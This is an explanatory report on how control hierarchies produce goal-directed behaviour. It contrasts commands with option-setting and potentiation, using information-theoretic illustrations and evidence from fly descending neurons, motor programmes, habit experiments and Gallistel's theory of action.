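# How control hierarchies produce goal-directed behaviour: setting options and issuing commands

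## Levels, goals, and the difference between options and commands

In a control hierarchy, the output of one controller changes how another controller, nearer to the final behaviour, responds. A controller is anything that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and so affects what happens next, such as a nerve circuit, a thermostat, a layer of software or a foreman. In an animal, the brain acts on circuits in the spinal cord, which act on the muscles. In a firm, the head office writes to a branch manager, who gives the staff their work for the day.

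People often say that a whole control hierarchy pursues a goal, as when an animal looks for food or a firm tries to open a shop by March. How the levels produce this behaviour is less obvious. A higher level can dictate each movement of the lower one, or it can make some movements available and let local conditions determine which occurs. In either case, the behaviour may or may not keep to its goal when something goes wrong. Whether a higher level issues commands or sets options is easily confused with whether the behaviour keeps to its goal, and much of the subject consists in distinguishing the two.

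### Control and containment

"Hierarchy" also has a broader meaning that does not involve control. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, defined a hierarchy as a system of interrelated subsystems, each of them also a hierarchy, down to some lowest level of elementary parts. A diamond is a hierarchy by that definition, because it consists of carbon atoms, which consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. A book is also one, with its chapters, paragraphs and sentences. Simon reserved the term "formal hierarchy" for the narrower case in which every unit has a "boss" who is the subordinate of a higher boss. He added that even in human organisations this exists only on paper, because the parts of a real organisation have many relations besides the lines of authority.

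Later writers in this tradition separated levels of composition from levels of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) describes a level of control as constraining the processes below it, for example by limiting their degrees of freedom (the number of independent ways they can vary).

Control requires more than limiting freedom. A crystal limits the freedom of its atoms, but nobody would say that it controls them. Pattee (1969), in *Physical Conditions for Primitive Functional Hierarchies*, argues that a collection that controls its members has to impose constraints that vary over time, because function is a process and a permanent loss of freedom gives only structure. His example is the enzyme, whose many moving parts jointly act on a few variables of the molecule it works on, with the simple result that a chemical bond forms much faster.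 An ordinary growing crystal fails his test, because saying that its surface "classifies" each arriving ion by charge and "records" the result by binding it only gives two extra names to a single local attraction. Pattee was readier to speak of control where a crystal grows around a screw dislocation, a flaw in the lattice that speeds growth and keeps propagating itself long after the atoms that began it are buried.

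For behaviour, a workable test of whether one unit is above another is whether changing its output changes what the other does with the same input. The higher unit does not have to contain the lower one. For example, the brain does not contain the spinal cord, and a foreman does not contain his crew.

*Hierarchical Control*, a textbook section on the design of artificial agents, describes a delivery robot with three layers. The top layer holds a list of places to visit, looks up the coordinates of the next place and sends them to the middle layer with a time limit of 200 steps. The middle layer chooses the steering. If the robot's whisker touches an obstacle, the robot turns left; otherwise it turns towards the target, or goes straight if the target is roughly ahead. The bottom layer carries out the steering and reports the robot's position, its heading and the state of the whisker. Commands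 pass down through the layers, and sensed information loses detail as it passes up, so the top layer receives only a signal that the robot has arrived or has run out of time.

### Persistence and plasticity

The traditional way to tell whether a system like this has a goal, which goes back to Sommerhoff in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1979, is to look for persistence and plasticity in its behaviour. Persistence is returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the same course or outcome from many starting points. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, give the example of a student walking to class. She shows persistence when she stops to say hello to a friend and then heads for the lecture hall again. She shows plasticity by getting there from either the dining hall or her dormitory.

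Lee and McShea also turned the two marks into numbers. For persistence, take the fraction of an entity's moves that bring it nearer the goal, G/N, and correct for R, the fraction that random movement would achieve:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

On an open line R is one half. A beeline scores 1 for persistence and chance scores 0. Plasticity is 1 divided by the slope of a straight line fitted to path length against starting distance, so a beeline again scores 1 and detours score less. When Lee and McShea measured the persistence of *E. coli* bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient, it was around 0.04 over most of the gradient, so this standard example of a goal-directed organism barely beats chance from one half-second to the next. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly separate components. For example, someone who zigzags towards a goal in tiny steps,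 nearly all of them slightly in the right direction, has high persistence and low plasticity.

These marks do not prove that a system has a goal. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom after any moderate push and from any point on the side, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau traces Nagel's attempts to exclude such cases. Nagel later proposed that in a goal-directed system, the match between disturbance and correction must depend on how the system is built, and not on the laws of nature alone. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau replies that the same holds for the marble, because nothing brings it back if the bowl is smashed. Requiring several independent restoring forces doesn't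 help either. If a steel pendulum hangs over a magnet, gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but it has no more of a goal than it had without the magnet. Bedau concludes that any value-free definition will fail in this way.

He may be right about definitions, but comparing two controllers doesn't require one. Even if the marble is a false positive, we can still use persistence and plasticity to find out which of two arrangements holds its course better. Lee and McShea themselves decline to name a score above which a system counts as goal-directed.

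A system can be controlled from above without pursuing a goal, so it is the opposite mistake to credit a goal to anything that runs under a programme. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, recalls Nagel's counterexample of the knee-jerk reflex, which is controlled by a programme but lacks persistence.

The student gets back to her path because she can see that she has left it. This is feedback, the use of the sensed results of action to correct further action. Engineers call control without feedback open-loop. Other explanations of persistence include McShea's theory that a larger surrounding "field" directs the moving entity, but feedback is the one that most obviously fits at a particular level of a control hierarchy.

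### Commands and options

A command is a signal from a higher level that fixes what the lower level does, whatever the local conditions. An option here is a behaviour that the lower level may carry out. The higher level sets options by making some of these behaviours available, likely or permitted, and local conditions determine which occurs and how.

Most real signals partly command and partly leave options open. "Pick up the cup" commands the arm to do that task and not another, such as waving, but it doesn't specify how the muscles should do it. How far the elbow bends and how hard the fingers grip depend on where the cup stands and how full it is. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control hierarchy* gives a longer chain, in which each goal controls the setting of the one below it (called the reference value in feedback control). Each step down settles something that the step above left open.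 Survival requires water, which requires drinking a glass of it, which requires bringing the glass to the lips, which requires a steady hand.

Whether a signal is a command depends on which behaviour is at issue and in how much detail it is described. When the delivery robot's top layer sends a pair of coordinates, it commands the destination and leaves the steering open. One layer down, "turn left" specifies the direction completely. The difference between options and commands is also one of degree. "Pick up the cup by its handle, with your left hand" leaves less open about the arm's movement than "pick up the cup" does, though it still leaves a good deal open.

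Information theory can make the distinction between options and commands more exact. The following illustration is original to this report. Let U be the higher signal, S the local conditions and A the behaviour. H(A|U) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the behaviour once the signal is known. It is zero for a pure command, and any higher value means that the signal leaves some latitude.

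Latitude can be worthless, however. A lower level that twitches at random has plenty of it. The useful kind has to involve the local conditions, and I(A;S|U) measures that involvement: it is the part of the remaining uncertainty that disappears once one learns S as well. The two quantities fit together as

H(A|U) = I(A;S|U) + H(A|U,S)

where the last term is noise, the variation that neither the signal nor the circumstances account for.

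Suppose a vehicle meets an obstacle on its left or right, equally often, and has to swerve to the other side. Under the standing command "swerve left", H(A|U) is zero and the vehicle crashes half the time. Under the instruction "get past it", with a working sensor, H(A|U) and I(A;S|U) are both one bit and the vehicle never crashes. If a coin toss replaces the sensor, H(A|U) is still one bit, but I(A;S|U) falls to zero and the vehicle again crashes half the time. With a sensor that errs one time in ten, I(A;S|U) is about 0.53 bits.

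A positive I(A;S|U) is necessary for useful latitude but does not guarantee it, since a vehicle that reliably steers *into* the obstacle also scores a full bit. The score depends on the environment as well as on the lower level. If the obstacle is always on the left, S never varies and the score is zero, however good the sensor. The score also depends on the level at which A is described. If A is "gets past the obstacle", the well-equipped vehicle has no latitude.

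### A walk of twenty moves

The choice between options and commands does not by itself determine whether behaviour is persistent or brittle, as a second made-up example shows. A walker stands on a line, 20 places from its destination. Each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves the walker where it was. A higher level can direct the walker in three ways.

The first is a blind list of 20 commands, each reading "step forward". All 20 must succeed, which has a probability of 0.95^20, or about 0.36. A longer list helps little, because the walker must also stop in the right place. With 21 commands it ends exactly at the destination 38% of the time, but with 22 only 21% of the time, because it then tends to overshoot. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, by the philosophers Barandiaran and Rama, includes a meaningful ending among the minimal requirements of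 goal-directed behaviour, along with a beginning tied to the goal and compensation for disturbances on the way.

In the second arrangement, the top level receives the result of each attempt before commanding the next, until the walker arrives. With 25 tries, the walker can fail up to five times and still arrive, and the probability of five or fewer failures is about 99.9%. In the third, the top level sends one message at the start, "take any step that brings you closer", and the walker senses its own position.

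| | List of 20 commands | A command for every try | One instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives from 20 places away | 36% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Arrives after a push three places back | 0% | 87% | 87% |
| Arrives from 15 places away | 0.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Messages from the top | 20, all fixed beforehand | about 21, each after a report | 1 |

The second row tests persistence and the third tests plasticity, with a limit of 25 tries for the two arrangements that use feedback. The list fails both tests because it cannot make up the ground lost after a push, and from a nearer start it almost always carries the walker past the destination.

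Every message in the middle column is a pure command, so H(A|U) is zero at each try if the attempted move counts as the behaviour. The walker has no latitude, yet the system as a whole is exactly as persistent and as plastic as the one in which the walker decides for itself. The list's rigidity does harm only because the list has no feedback to correct it.

Surroundings can sometimes replace feedback. If a wall at the destination stops the walker from going any further, a walker that follows a fixed list of 25 forward steps, without sensing anything, arrives 99.9% of the time, much as the bowl brings back the marble. This works only if the walker starts on the near side of the wall. If it starts on the far side, the same list takes it further away, whereas a walker that senses which direction is closer turns round and can reach the destination if the wall has a gate.

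Option-setting moves the feedback from the top level to the walker, so less information has to reach the top. To command every step, the top level needs the outcome of each try before it can send the next message, and it needs the walker's correct position throughout. To give the single instruction, it needs none of this, not even the direction of the destination. The walker must instead be able to tell whether a step brings it closer. If it lacks that ability and picks its direction at random under the same instruction, it has a full bit of latitude at each try, all of it noise, and its chance of covering the 20 places in 25 tries is below two in 100,000.

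## Commands: stored sequences and command neurons

People and animals seem to rely on something like a blind list of commands when they have to act quickly, even though such a list did badly in the walk of twenty moves. Psychologists call this a motor programme, a stored sequence of movements that, once started, runs without waiting for feedback. Much of the evidence for motor programmes comes from behaviour that looks too fast for any other kind of control.

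### Lashley's argument

In the early twentieth century, many psychologists explained a skilled sequence as a chain of reflexes. On this account, the feel of each key a pianist strikes triggers the next stroke. Karl Lashley attacked this explanation in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951). He pointed out that a pianist's fingers can make 16 strokes a second, while a person needs about an eighth of a second to react to a touch or to the felt position of a limb. By the time the feel of one stroke could trigger a movement, the pianist has already made the next stroke and the one after that is due. Lashley concluded that the brain must arrange the order beforehand.

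He also had an argument that doesn't depend on speed. "Right" and "tire" use roughly the same speech movements in opposite orders, so a given tongue movement can't always trigger the same next movement.

Later movements also change earlier ones. Uithol, van Rooij and colleagues give the example of "tulip" in *Hierarchies in Action and Motor Control*. Speakers round their lips for the "u" before they pronounce the "t", which slightly changes the "t". A reflex chain can't explain this, because a sound that hasn't happened yet produces no sensation. The example also fits poorly with the simplest picture of a motor programme, a string of fixed items, because the "t" in "tulip" is not quite the same as the "t" in "tip".

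The argument from speed rules out only the feel of one stroke as the cue for the very next stroke. Feedback could still arrive late and alter a stroke two or three places later, and a pianist who hears a wrong note can slow down before the end of the run. Reflexes through the spinal cord are also faster than the reactions Lashley had in mind. His figures support a period of about an eighth of a second in which movement runs without sensory feedback, much shorter than most sequences that people call motor programmes.

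### Command neurons

In 1964 Cornelis Wiersma and Kazuo Ikeda reported that stimulating a single nerve fibre in a crayfish could make its swimmerets, the small paddles under the abdomen, beat in a coordinated rhythm. Circuits in the abdomen produced the rhythm, so the stimulation only had to start them and did not need to be rhythmic itself. Wiersma and Ikeda called cells that start a motor programme in this way command interneurons.

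Other researchers soon applied the name loosely, and in *The Command Neuron Concept* (1978) Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss proposed that a command neuron must be both sufficient and necessary for its behaviour. To test sufficiency, an experimenter makes the cell fire in its normal pattern and sees whether the complete behaviour follows. To test necessity, the experimenter silences the cell and sees whether the usual stimulus still produces the behaviour.

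Few cells are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. If several cells can each start the same behaviour, none is necessary, because the others can still start it when one is silenced. If the behaviour takes many cells acting together, none is sufficient. The test is also difficult in practice, because an electrode or a laser can drive a cell much harder than the animal ever does, and the result may then reveal little about what the cell normally does.

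One recent candidate for command neurons is a pair in the fruit fly larva, which glues itself to a surface before metamorphosis. In *Triggering and modulation of a complex behavior by a single peptidergic command*, Fernandez-Acosta, Zanini and colleagues (2025) found that silencing the pair abolished this behaviour. Activating it with light triggered something like the behaviour, but only during a restricted period in development. The pair is therefore necessary, but sufficient only when the larva is ready to respond.

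The test also does not specify how finely to describe "the behaviour". A small cluster of neurons is necessary and sufficient for the fly's wing threat, but the fly does not need it for other aggressive acts such as lunging. Cao studied the circuits below this cluster in a thesis at the California Institute of Technology. In a threat, the fly can flexibly combine raising its wings, pumping them, turning and charging. The cluster commands a threat but does not seem to determine which of these movements the fly makes, or when.

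### Orders from the fly's brain

Much of the recent work concerns descending neurons, which run from the fly's brain to its nerve cord, the insect counterpart of the spinal cord. A fly has only about 1,300 of them. *Descending control of motor sequences in Drosophila*, a review, concludes that they generally convey which behaviour to perform, not the details of each movement. The evidence about how they do this seemed to conflict, because activating just two of them can make a fly walk, yet many are active whenever a fly walks of its own accord.

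*Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control* (Braun, Hurtak and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to reconcile the two observations. The researchers studied three sets of "command-like" neurons, whose activation is enough to produce a behaviour that can also occur without them. They made these neurons sensitive to light, shone a laser on the fly's neck for five seconds at a time, and recorded the activity of other descending neurons. Stimulating each of the three sets also activated other descending neurons, and a wiring diagram of the fly's brain showed direct connections that could account for this.

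The researchers then cut off the flies' heads. A headless fly can live for hours, and light can still activate the severed fibres of its descending neurons. But those fibres can no longer recruit other descending neurons, because that recruitment happens in the brain.

| Neurons activated | Intact fly | Other descending neurons directly downstream | Headless fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNp09 (2 cells) | Walks forwards | 32 | Contracts its abdomen |
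| aDN2 (2 cells) | Grooms its antennae | 23 | Moves its front legs towards its neck |
| MDN (4 cells) | Walks backwards | 14 | Walks backwards |

Nine more sets of neurons fitted the same pattern. Neurons with many partners no longer produced their usual behaviour in headless flies. DNb02, for example, has 20 partners and makes an intact fly turn, but it only makes a headless fly flex its front legs. Neurons with few or no partners drove simple movements, such as a dip of the abdomen, which headless flies could still make.

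Laser light might activate cells that natural behaviour doesn't, so Braun and colleagues compared their recordings with spontaneous movement. The patterns were largely similar for backward walking, but for forward walking the laser also activated a small group of cells that stayed silent when the fly walked spontaneously. Another concern is that decapitation removes all the brain's signals, not just those of the recruited neurons. Silencing some of the descending neurons with light was a gentler method, but it made the flies groom, which spoiled the comparison. Still, some flies walked backwards without a head, which shows that the operation leaves the legs working, and the number of a cell's partners also predicted the outcome in the nine later sets.

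So the "command" to walk forwards mostly triggers a network of other descending neurons. The backward-walking cells are closer to the traditional idea of a command neuron, and *Distributed control of motor circuits for backward walking in Drosophila* (Feng, Sen and colleagues, 2020) had already presented them as a model case of command-type control. But even these four cells rely on circuits in the nerve cord to move the legs.

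A later wiring diagram of the brain and nerve cord together suggests how much happens at lower levels of the hierarchy. In *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026) estimated how strongly each neuron could influence every other. The neurons that drive muscles, glands and internal organs were mostly influenced most strongly by sensors in their own part of the body, forming many local feedback loops linked by descending neurons. One descending neuron, DNp10, drives landing and appears to extend the legs. Another neuron receives signals from leg sensors and could inhibit DNp10, so touching the ground might stop the signal to extend. Bates and colleagues caution that their estimates come from wiring alone and don't show that the connections work.

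*Connectomes*, another review, reports that experiments have confirmed two ways a fly can override a command to walk. Inhibitory neurons in the brain can suppress the descending neurons for walking, or neurons in the nerve cord can halt the stepping itself. With the second mechanism, the legs could presumably stop while the command was still arriving.

### Practised actions that run as one

In people, the best evidence for stored sequences comes from practised actions. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* uses the example of making tea. Someone who makes it every day may stop choosing each step and treat "make tea" as a single action, which psychologists call chunking. If the steps have merged, the outcome of one step should have little effect on the next.

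Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, tested this with a gambling game. Fifteen people played 270 rounds each. In each round, the player pressed one of two keys to bring up one of two slot machines, then pressed either key to play it. Key 1 brought up machine 1 on 70% of rounds and machine 2 on 30%, and key 2 did the reverse. On each machine, each key paid out with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2. The payout probabilities changed at random from time to time, so players had to keep exploring.

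The most informative rounds are those in which a player who has just won starts the new round with the same key press but gets the other machine. A player who then chooses the second key press afresh has no particular reason to repeat the one from the previous round, because it paid out on a different machine, whereas a player who launched both presses as one action will repeat it anyway.

The players did tend to repeat the second press. They didn't do so after a win if they began the new round with the other key, so they hadn't simply come to favour the winning key on any machine. Their timing also suggested that they were using action sequences, since they tended to repeat the second press only if they had won the previous round, had begun with the same key, and made the second press within 0.437 seconds. Dezfouli and Balleine also fitted two families of mathematical models to all the choices.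 The family that included action sequences was the better one with a probability of about 0.99.

The players were only partly insensitive to what happened midway. They were much more likely to repeat a winning second press when the same machine came up again. Ignoring the machine also lost them few wins. If each key is equally likely to be good or bad, a blind press on the unexpected machine wins 45% of the time. A player who knew which keys were good would win 57.5% of the time, because at least one of the two keys is good in three cases out of four. Running the sequence therefore loses at most one win in eight such rounds, and less for a real player, who has to guess. People might be less willing to let a sequence run if a wrong second step could injure them.

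*Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) reports something similar in rats. Early in training on a version of the game, the rats began each new round with whichever press had come just before the reward. Later they learned that the game had two stages and also began to run pairs of presses as sequences.

### Rival accounts of habit

Psychologists disagree about whether habits are such sequences. They usually contrast habits with goal-directed behaviour, which they define more narrowly than as persistence and plasticity. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that behaviour is goal-directed in this narrower sense if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and if the person or animal wants that outcome when choosing.

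On the traditional account, a habit is a link between a situation and a response. Repetition strengthens the link until the situation elicits the action regardless of its consequences, and the habit then competes with goal-directed control. A newer version borrows from reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward. In this version, the habit system tracks how much reward each action has produced, without a model of what leads to what, and some arbiter decides at each step whether this system or the goal-directed one controls behaviour. Balleine and Dezfouli object that nobody has established whether such an arbiter exists.

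One proposal is that goal-directed and habitual control work together. In this account, a goal-directed system chooses among single actions and whole sequences, and a habit is an action inside a sequence. The proposal also draws on an older theory, in which a situation first creates an urge to respond, the urge calls the outcome to mind, and the value of the outcome releases or blocks the action. If the action is a sequence, this check happens once, at the start.

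The slot-machine results favour sequences over a system that chooses anew at each step, since such a system should respond to the machine in front of it. They show that chunking can produce behaviour that looks habitual, but not that all habits are chunks. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that a score-keeping habit system could be running alongside the sequences, or even choosing them. The results also come from 15 people playing a game with only two steps.

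The chunking account does have an advantage in testing, because it predicts a specific behaviour, the quick repetition of a particular second action. Experimenters usually classify an action as a habit because it fails to respond to a change in its consequences, but Balleine and Dezfouli point out that a confused or forgetful animal fails in the same way. The usual methods may also exaggerate the rivalry between habits and goals. The editorial on habits notes that experimenters demonstrate a habit most convincingly when it conflicts with what the person wants, so they often design experiments to make the two compete.

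### A chooser with a goal and a sequence without one

Dezfouli and Balleine illustrate their theory with someone whose goal-directed system decides to eat at a restaurant across the road. That system launches a habit with three steps: walk to the crossing point, look left, cross. Control then returns to the goal-directed system, which chooses from the menu. While the habit runs, looking left is only a movement, and what the person sees doesn't affect whether they cross. Taken literally, this means they would cross even if a car were coming. Dezfouli and Balleine therefore allow the goal-directed system to try to take back control when a sequence becomes inappropriate.

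The person is pursuing lunch throughout, but the crossing habit does not itself persist toward a goal. If something disrupts the habit, only the system that launched it can correct it, either by interrupting it or by choosing again when it ends.

This division of labour can greatly reduce the number of commands without making the walker less likely to arrive on time. Suppose the earlier walker, 20 places from its destination, gets a list of 20 forward steps, which runs without any feedback. When the list ends, the top level checks the remaining distance and sends a new list of exactly that length, repeating this until the walker arrives. No list can overshoot, so the walker has a 99.9% chance of arriving within 25 tries, the same as with a separate command for every try. The top level sends an average of about 1.7 lists, instead of about 21 separate commands.

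The arrangement fails when a correction can't wait until the end of the list. If a gust of wind pushes the walker three places forward in the middle of the first list, the remaining steps will usually carry it past the destination. People have the same problem when they finish a familiar sequence even though they now want something else, which psychologists call a capture error. For example, someone going to the dentist might drive the usual route to work. Longer sequences require less checking, but they leave more time for these errors to occur.

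Commands are worth these risks in some circumstances. The fly's giant fibre neurons, which trigger a rapid, stereotyped escape, connect to only three or four other descending neurons and can trigger it even in a headless fly. When a predator is close, jumping immediately is probably better than taking time to aim. A fixed sequence is also predictable, which helps if other parts of the system have to coordinate with it. If the commands are detailed enough, the lower level needs only the ability to carry them out, not judgement.

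Some part of the system must still supply that detail, though. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step can turn out in two ways, and the right next step depends on everything that has happened so far. To cover every case, the top level would need 1,023 separate instructions, and for twenty steps it would need more than a million. It would also have to sense how each step turned out to select the right instruction, so the sequence would no longer be open-loop. The fly's brain has about 1,300 descending neurons to direct a nerve cord of some 20,000 neurons, and brief commands are enough because the cord can already coordinate the legs.

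## Potentiation: making behaviours ready without triggering them

A command from the fly's brain starts a behaviour, even when the nerve cord supplies most of the detail. A higher level can also have a weaker influence by changing how readily a lower circuit responds to the next touch, smell or sight, without starting a behaviour itself.

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel built a general theory of action around this influence in his book *The Organization of Action* (1980). *Précis of Gallistel's The organization of action* (1981) gives the central idea that higher circuits govern lower ones by "selective potentiation and depotentiation", which means raising the readiness of some units to operate and lowering that of others. The higher circuit thereby sets the overall pattern of behaviour and leaves the details to the lower ones.

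### Three elementary units

Gallistel begins with the smallest units of behaviour that still count as actions. He describes three kinds, and the eyes provide examples of two.

A reflex is a more or less fixed response to a stimulus. When the head turns left, sensors in the inner ear make the eyes turn right by about the same amount, which keeps the gaze steady. The inner ear doesn't sense eye movements, so this reflex is open-loop. If the eyes turn too little, nothing in the reflex corrects them at the time.

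A servomechanism uses feedback to correct errors. When the whole scene drifts across the retina, as it does for a passenger looking out of a train window, the eyes move to reduce the drift, and any remaining drift keeps them moving.

An oscillator produces a rhythm without needing rhythmic input. In 1911 Thomas Graham Brown cut the spinal cords of cats and the sensory nerves from their hind legs, and the leg muscles still alternated for a while as they do in walking.

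Gallistel later counted five kinds instead of three, so the exact number matters little. Only the servomechanism corrects its own errors, which is what matters for goals. If an animal made of reflexes and oscillators keeps to a course, the way they combine must explain it.

### Readiness and triggers

The mating posture of the female rat is a simple case. When a male mounts her, the touch on her flanks and rump makes her arch her back. The touch does this reliably when her ovarian hormones have prepared the circuit, but rarely otherwise. The hormones raise the readiness of the response for some hours without triggering it, and the touch determines when it happens.

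Selective potentiation in Gallistel's theory works the same way, but on several units at once. A higher unit makes some lower units more ready to act and others less ready. A readied unit does nothing until its own trigger arrives, which may be something in the surroundings or another unit's activity. Local conditions then determine how fast, how strongly and in what direction it acts. Gallistel compared a readied unit to an actor who has permission to go on stage but still needs the right props or an entrance cue.

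Aggression researchers similarly distinguish stimuli that motivate an animal from stimuli that release and direct its movements. *Author's Response*, a reply to critics of a theory of fighting and submission in mammals, treats this distinction as central.

A made-up rule shows how potentiation relates to commands. Let r be a unit's readiness and s the strength of its trigger, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the unit operates whenever

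r + s ≥ 1

At a readiness of 0.2, the unit needs a trigger of at least 0.8. At 0.9, almost any trigger will do. If the higher level raises r to 1, the unit operates with no trigger at all, so the higher level has in effect issued a command. If it lowers r below zero, even the strongest trigger fails, and the behaviour is in effect prohibited. On this rule, potentiation lies between prohibition and command, and a higher level could move among the three by changing r alone.

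Readiness and trigger might multiply instead of adding, so that the unit operates when r × s is large enough. In that case, no amount of readiness could make up for a missing trigger. Konrad Lorenz's captive starling went through the motions of hunting and catching flies in a room that seemed to have none, which is evidence for addition. Most of the experiments below seem to fit multiplication better. The rule may well differ between units, and the question hardly arises for an oscillator, because it needs no outside stimulus for each beat and making it ready enough switches it on.

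Setting readiness also takes far less signalling than dictating movement. The précis lists the degrees-of-freedom problem, or how a nervous system controls a body that can move in so many ways, among the theory's applications. Suppose an animal has 50 muscles with ten levels of force each, and resets them ten times a second. Specifying every setting would take 50 × log₂10, or about 166 bits, each time, and about 1,660 bits a second. That is an upper limit, since muscles work in groups and forces change smoothly. Choosing which of eight sets of behaviours to make ready takes three bits, and the choice can remain in effect for an hour.

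### Experiments on cats, chickens and frogs

Shik, Severin and Orlovsky published the best-known experiment in this area in 1966. They cut through the brainstems of cats to disconnect the forebrain, and held each cat over a treadmill. The cats did not walk of their own accord, but they walked when the researchers passed a train of electrical pulses into a small region of the midbrain. A stronger current made them walk faster, and increasing it further made them trot and then gallop.

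The pulses came much faster than the steps, and only their strength, not their rhythm, affected how the legs moved. A trot differs from a gallop in the order in which the four legs move, so changing only the strength of the signal from above completely reorganised the leg movements. The circuits in the spinal cord must therefore already have contained the gaits.

This is good evidence that the lower level determines the details. It is weaker evidence that a behaviour can be made ready without being triggered, because the current did start the walking, much as a command neuron would. The surroundings also influence these details. Cats with a severed spinal cord can learn to step on a moving belt with their hind legs, and they match their stepping to its speed with no signal from the brain.

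Forssberg, Grillner and Rossignol (1975) used cats of this kind in *Phase Dependent Reflex Reversal During Walking in Chronic Spinal Cats*. While the hind legs walked on the treadmill, the researchers touched the top of the paw at different moments in the step. If the leg was swinging forward, the touch made it bend more, which would lift the paw over an obstacle. If the leg was on the ground, where bending would have taken away the cat's support, the same touch made it straighten harder.

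So the stepping circuit changes how the leg responds to the same input, which puts it above the paw reflexes by the test of a control hierarchy. In each phase of a step, it readies one response and suppresses the other. Both levels are in the spinal cord, so a higher unit in Gallistel's sense need not be in the brain.

In other experiments, stimulation came closer to only making a behaviour ready. In 1966 MacDonnell and Flynn stimulated the hypothalamus of cats at points where the current made them attack rats. During stimulation, a touch near the mouth made the cat turn its head to bring its lips to the object, and a touch on the lips made its jaws open. Raising the current enlarged the area of skin where touch had these effects. When the researchers cut the nerves that carry touch from the muzzle, the cats had trouble biting. The current made the cat's mouth responsive to the touch of a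 rat, rather than producing the bite directly.

In *On the Functional Organisation of Drives* (1963), Erich von Holst and Ursula von Saint Paul reported a similar finding in chickens with electrodes in the brainstem. A current that made a cock attack a stuffed polecat produced only restlessness when there was nothing suitable to attack. The attack required both the current and a target, which is consistent with the multiplying rule.

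Ivan Sechenov demonstrated depotentiation even earlier, in the 1860s. He dipped a frog's leg in weak acid and timed how long the frog took to pull it out. When he placed a salt crystal on the exposed surface of the midbrain region, the frog took much longer. The reflex runs through the spinal cord, so something in the brain had lowered its readiness.

The frog's spinal cord can do much more than withdraw a leg. If an experimenter severs the cord from the brain and puts a drop of acid on the skin, the frog wipes the spot with a hind foot. Eduard Pflüger reported in 1853 that when he removed the foot that would normally do the wiping, the frog could use the other one after some failed attempts. *The Spinal Frog Takes into Account the Scheme of Its Body During the Wiping Reflex* (Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman, 1980) reports that the hind foot could still find an irritated spot on a front leg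 when the experimenters moved that leg to different positions. In later tests the frog could wipe accurately with a weight on its leg or with its knee partly immobilised.

The spinal frog shows persistence by trying again after a failure, and plasticity by reaching the same spot from different positions. This makes it harder to argue that the lower units are simple and all the purpose comes from above. A brain that raised the readiness of wiping would be releasing a unit that already reaches an outcome by variable means.

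### Motivation as a set of readied behaviours

Gallistel uses potentiation to explain motivation. On this account, hunger is a state in which the behaviours that tend to end in eating are ready together, while others are less ready than usual. The précis places the idea in a tradition that ethologists (who study animal behaviour in natural conditions) and physiological psychologists had long defended.

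A hypothetical predator with three units illustrates what the joint readiness achieves. The sight of prey at a distance triggers a chase, prey within reach triggers a grab, and prey in the paws triggers a bite. Each act succeeds four times in five. If it fails, the prey escapes to a distance. No unit includes anything about eating a meal or tracks the hunt's progress.

If the predator runs through chase, grab and bite once as a stored sequence, it eats 51% of the time. If hunger instead keeps all three units ready and the triggers determine which one operates, the predator can chase again when the prey slips away, because prey at a distance triggers a chase. It then eats within ten acts 96% of the time.

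Some of that advantage comes from trying again. A predator that blindly repeated the stored sequence would eat 88% of the time within ten acts, though many of those acts would be grabs and bites at nothing. The rest comes from feedback. Each act changes the predator's situation, and the new situation triggers the next act, so the feedback loop runs through the environment.

Hunger instead keeps the behaviours ready over time. If it lapsed after five acts, the predator would get to eat only 72% of the time. If it failed to ready the grab, the predator would chase for ever and never eat. The higher unit has to ready the right set of behaviours, keep them ready until the animal has eaten, and then stop.

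*Operant Behavior*, a textbook chapter, separates behaviour explained by what comes before it, such as a reflex, from behaviour explained by what follows. Joint potentiation connects the two. The stimulus just before each chase or grab explains that act, but the three units become ready together because together they lead to a meal. Natural selection could produce such a set because animals that readied a useless combination would have starved.

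The small seashore snail *Littorina* shows how much potentiation can achieve with a simple mechanism. Gottfried Fraenkel studied it in 1927, and Gallistel drew on his work. The snail crawls upwards and away from light, but if it is underwater and upside down, it crawls towards light. A submerged snail therefore climbs a rock, enters the first dark crack, and crawls up the back wall and onto the roof, where it is upside down. The light at the entrance then attracts it, so it leaves the crack and keeps climbing. Above the water the reversal does not occur, so the snail stays in the next crack it enters.

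The snail ends up in a sheltered place near the high-tide line, and if a wave washes it down, it will climb back. It can do this without representing that place. The reversal happens when the snail is wet and upside down, which usually means it is in the wrong crack. This arrangement should fail wherever those signs are misleading. A lamp at the back of an underwater crack should keep an upside-down snail inside.

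This is a general weakness of persistence by joint potentiation. The animal recovers from a disturbance only if its new situation triggers one of the readied units and that unit leads back towards the outcome. The invented predator recovers when its prey runs off across open ground. If the prey goes down a hole, and a hole triggers none of the readied units, the hunt stops, however hungry the predator is.

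Explaining behaviour by readiness also risks circularity. If the only evidence that an animal's attack units are ready is that it attacks, calling them ready doesn't explain the attack. Koolhaas and Miczek raised a similar problem with the theory of fighting and submission. *Author's Response* acknowledges that both asked for the criteria by which something counts as a motivational mechanism. Fentress, commenting on the same theory in *Motives*, took motives to be metaphors.

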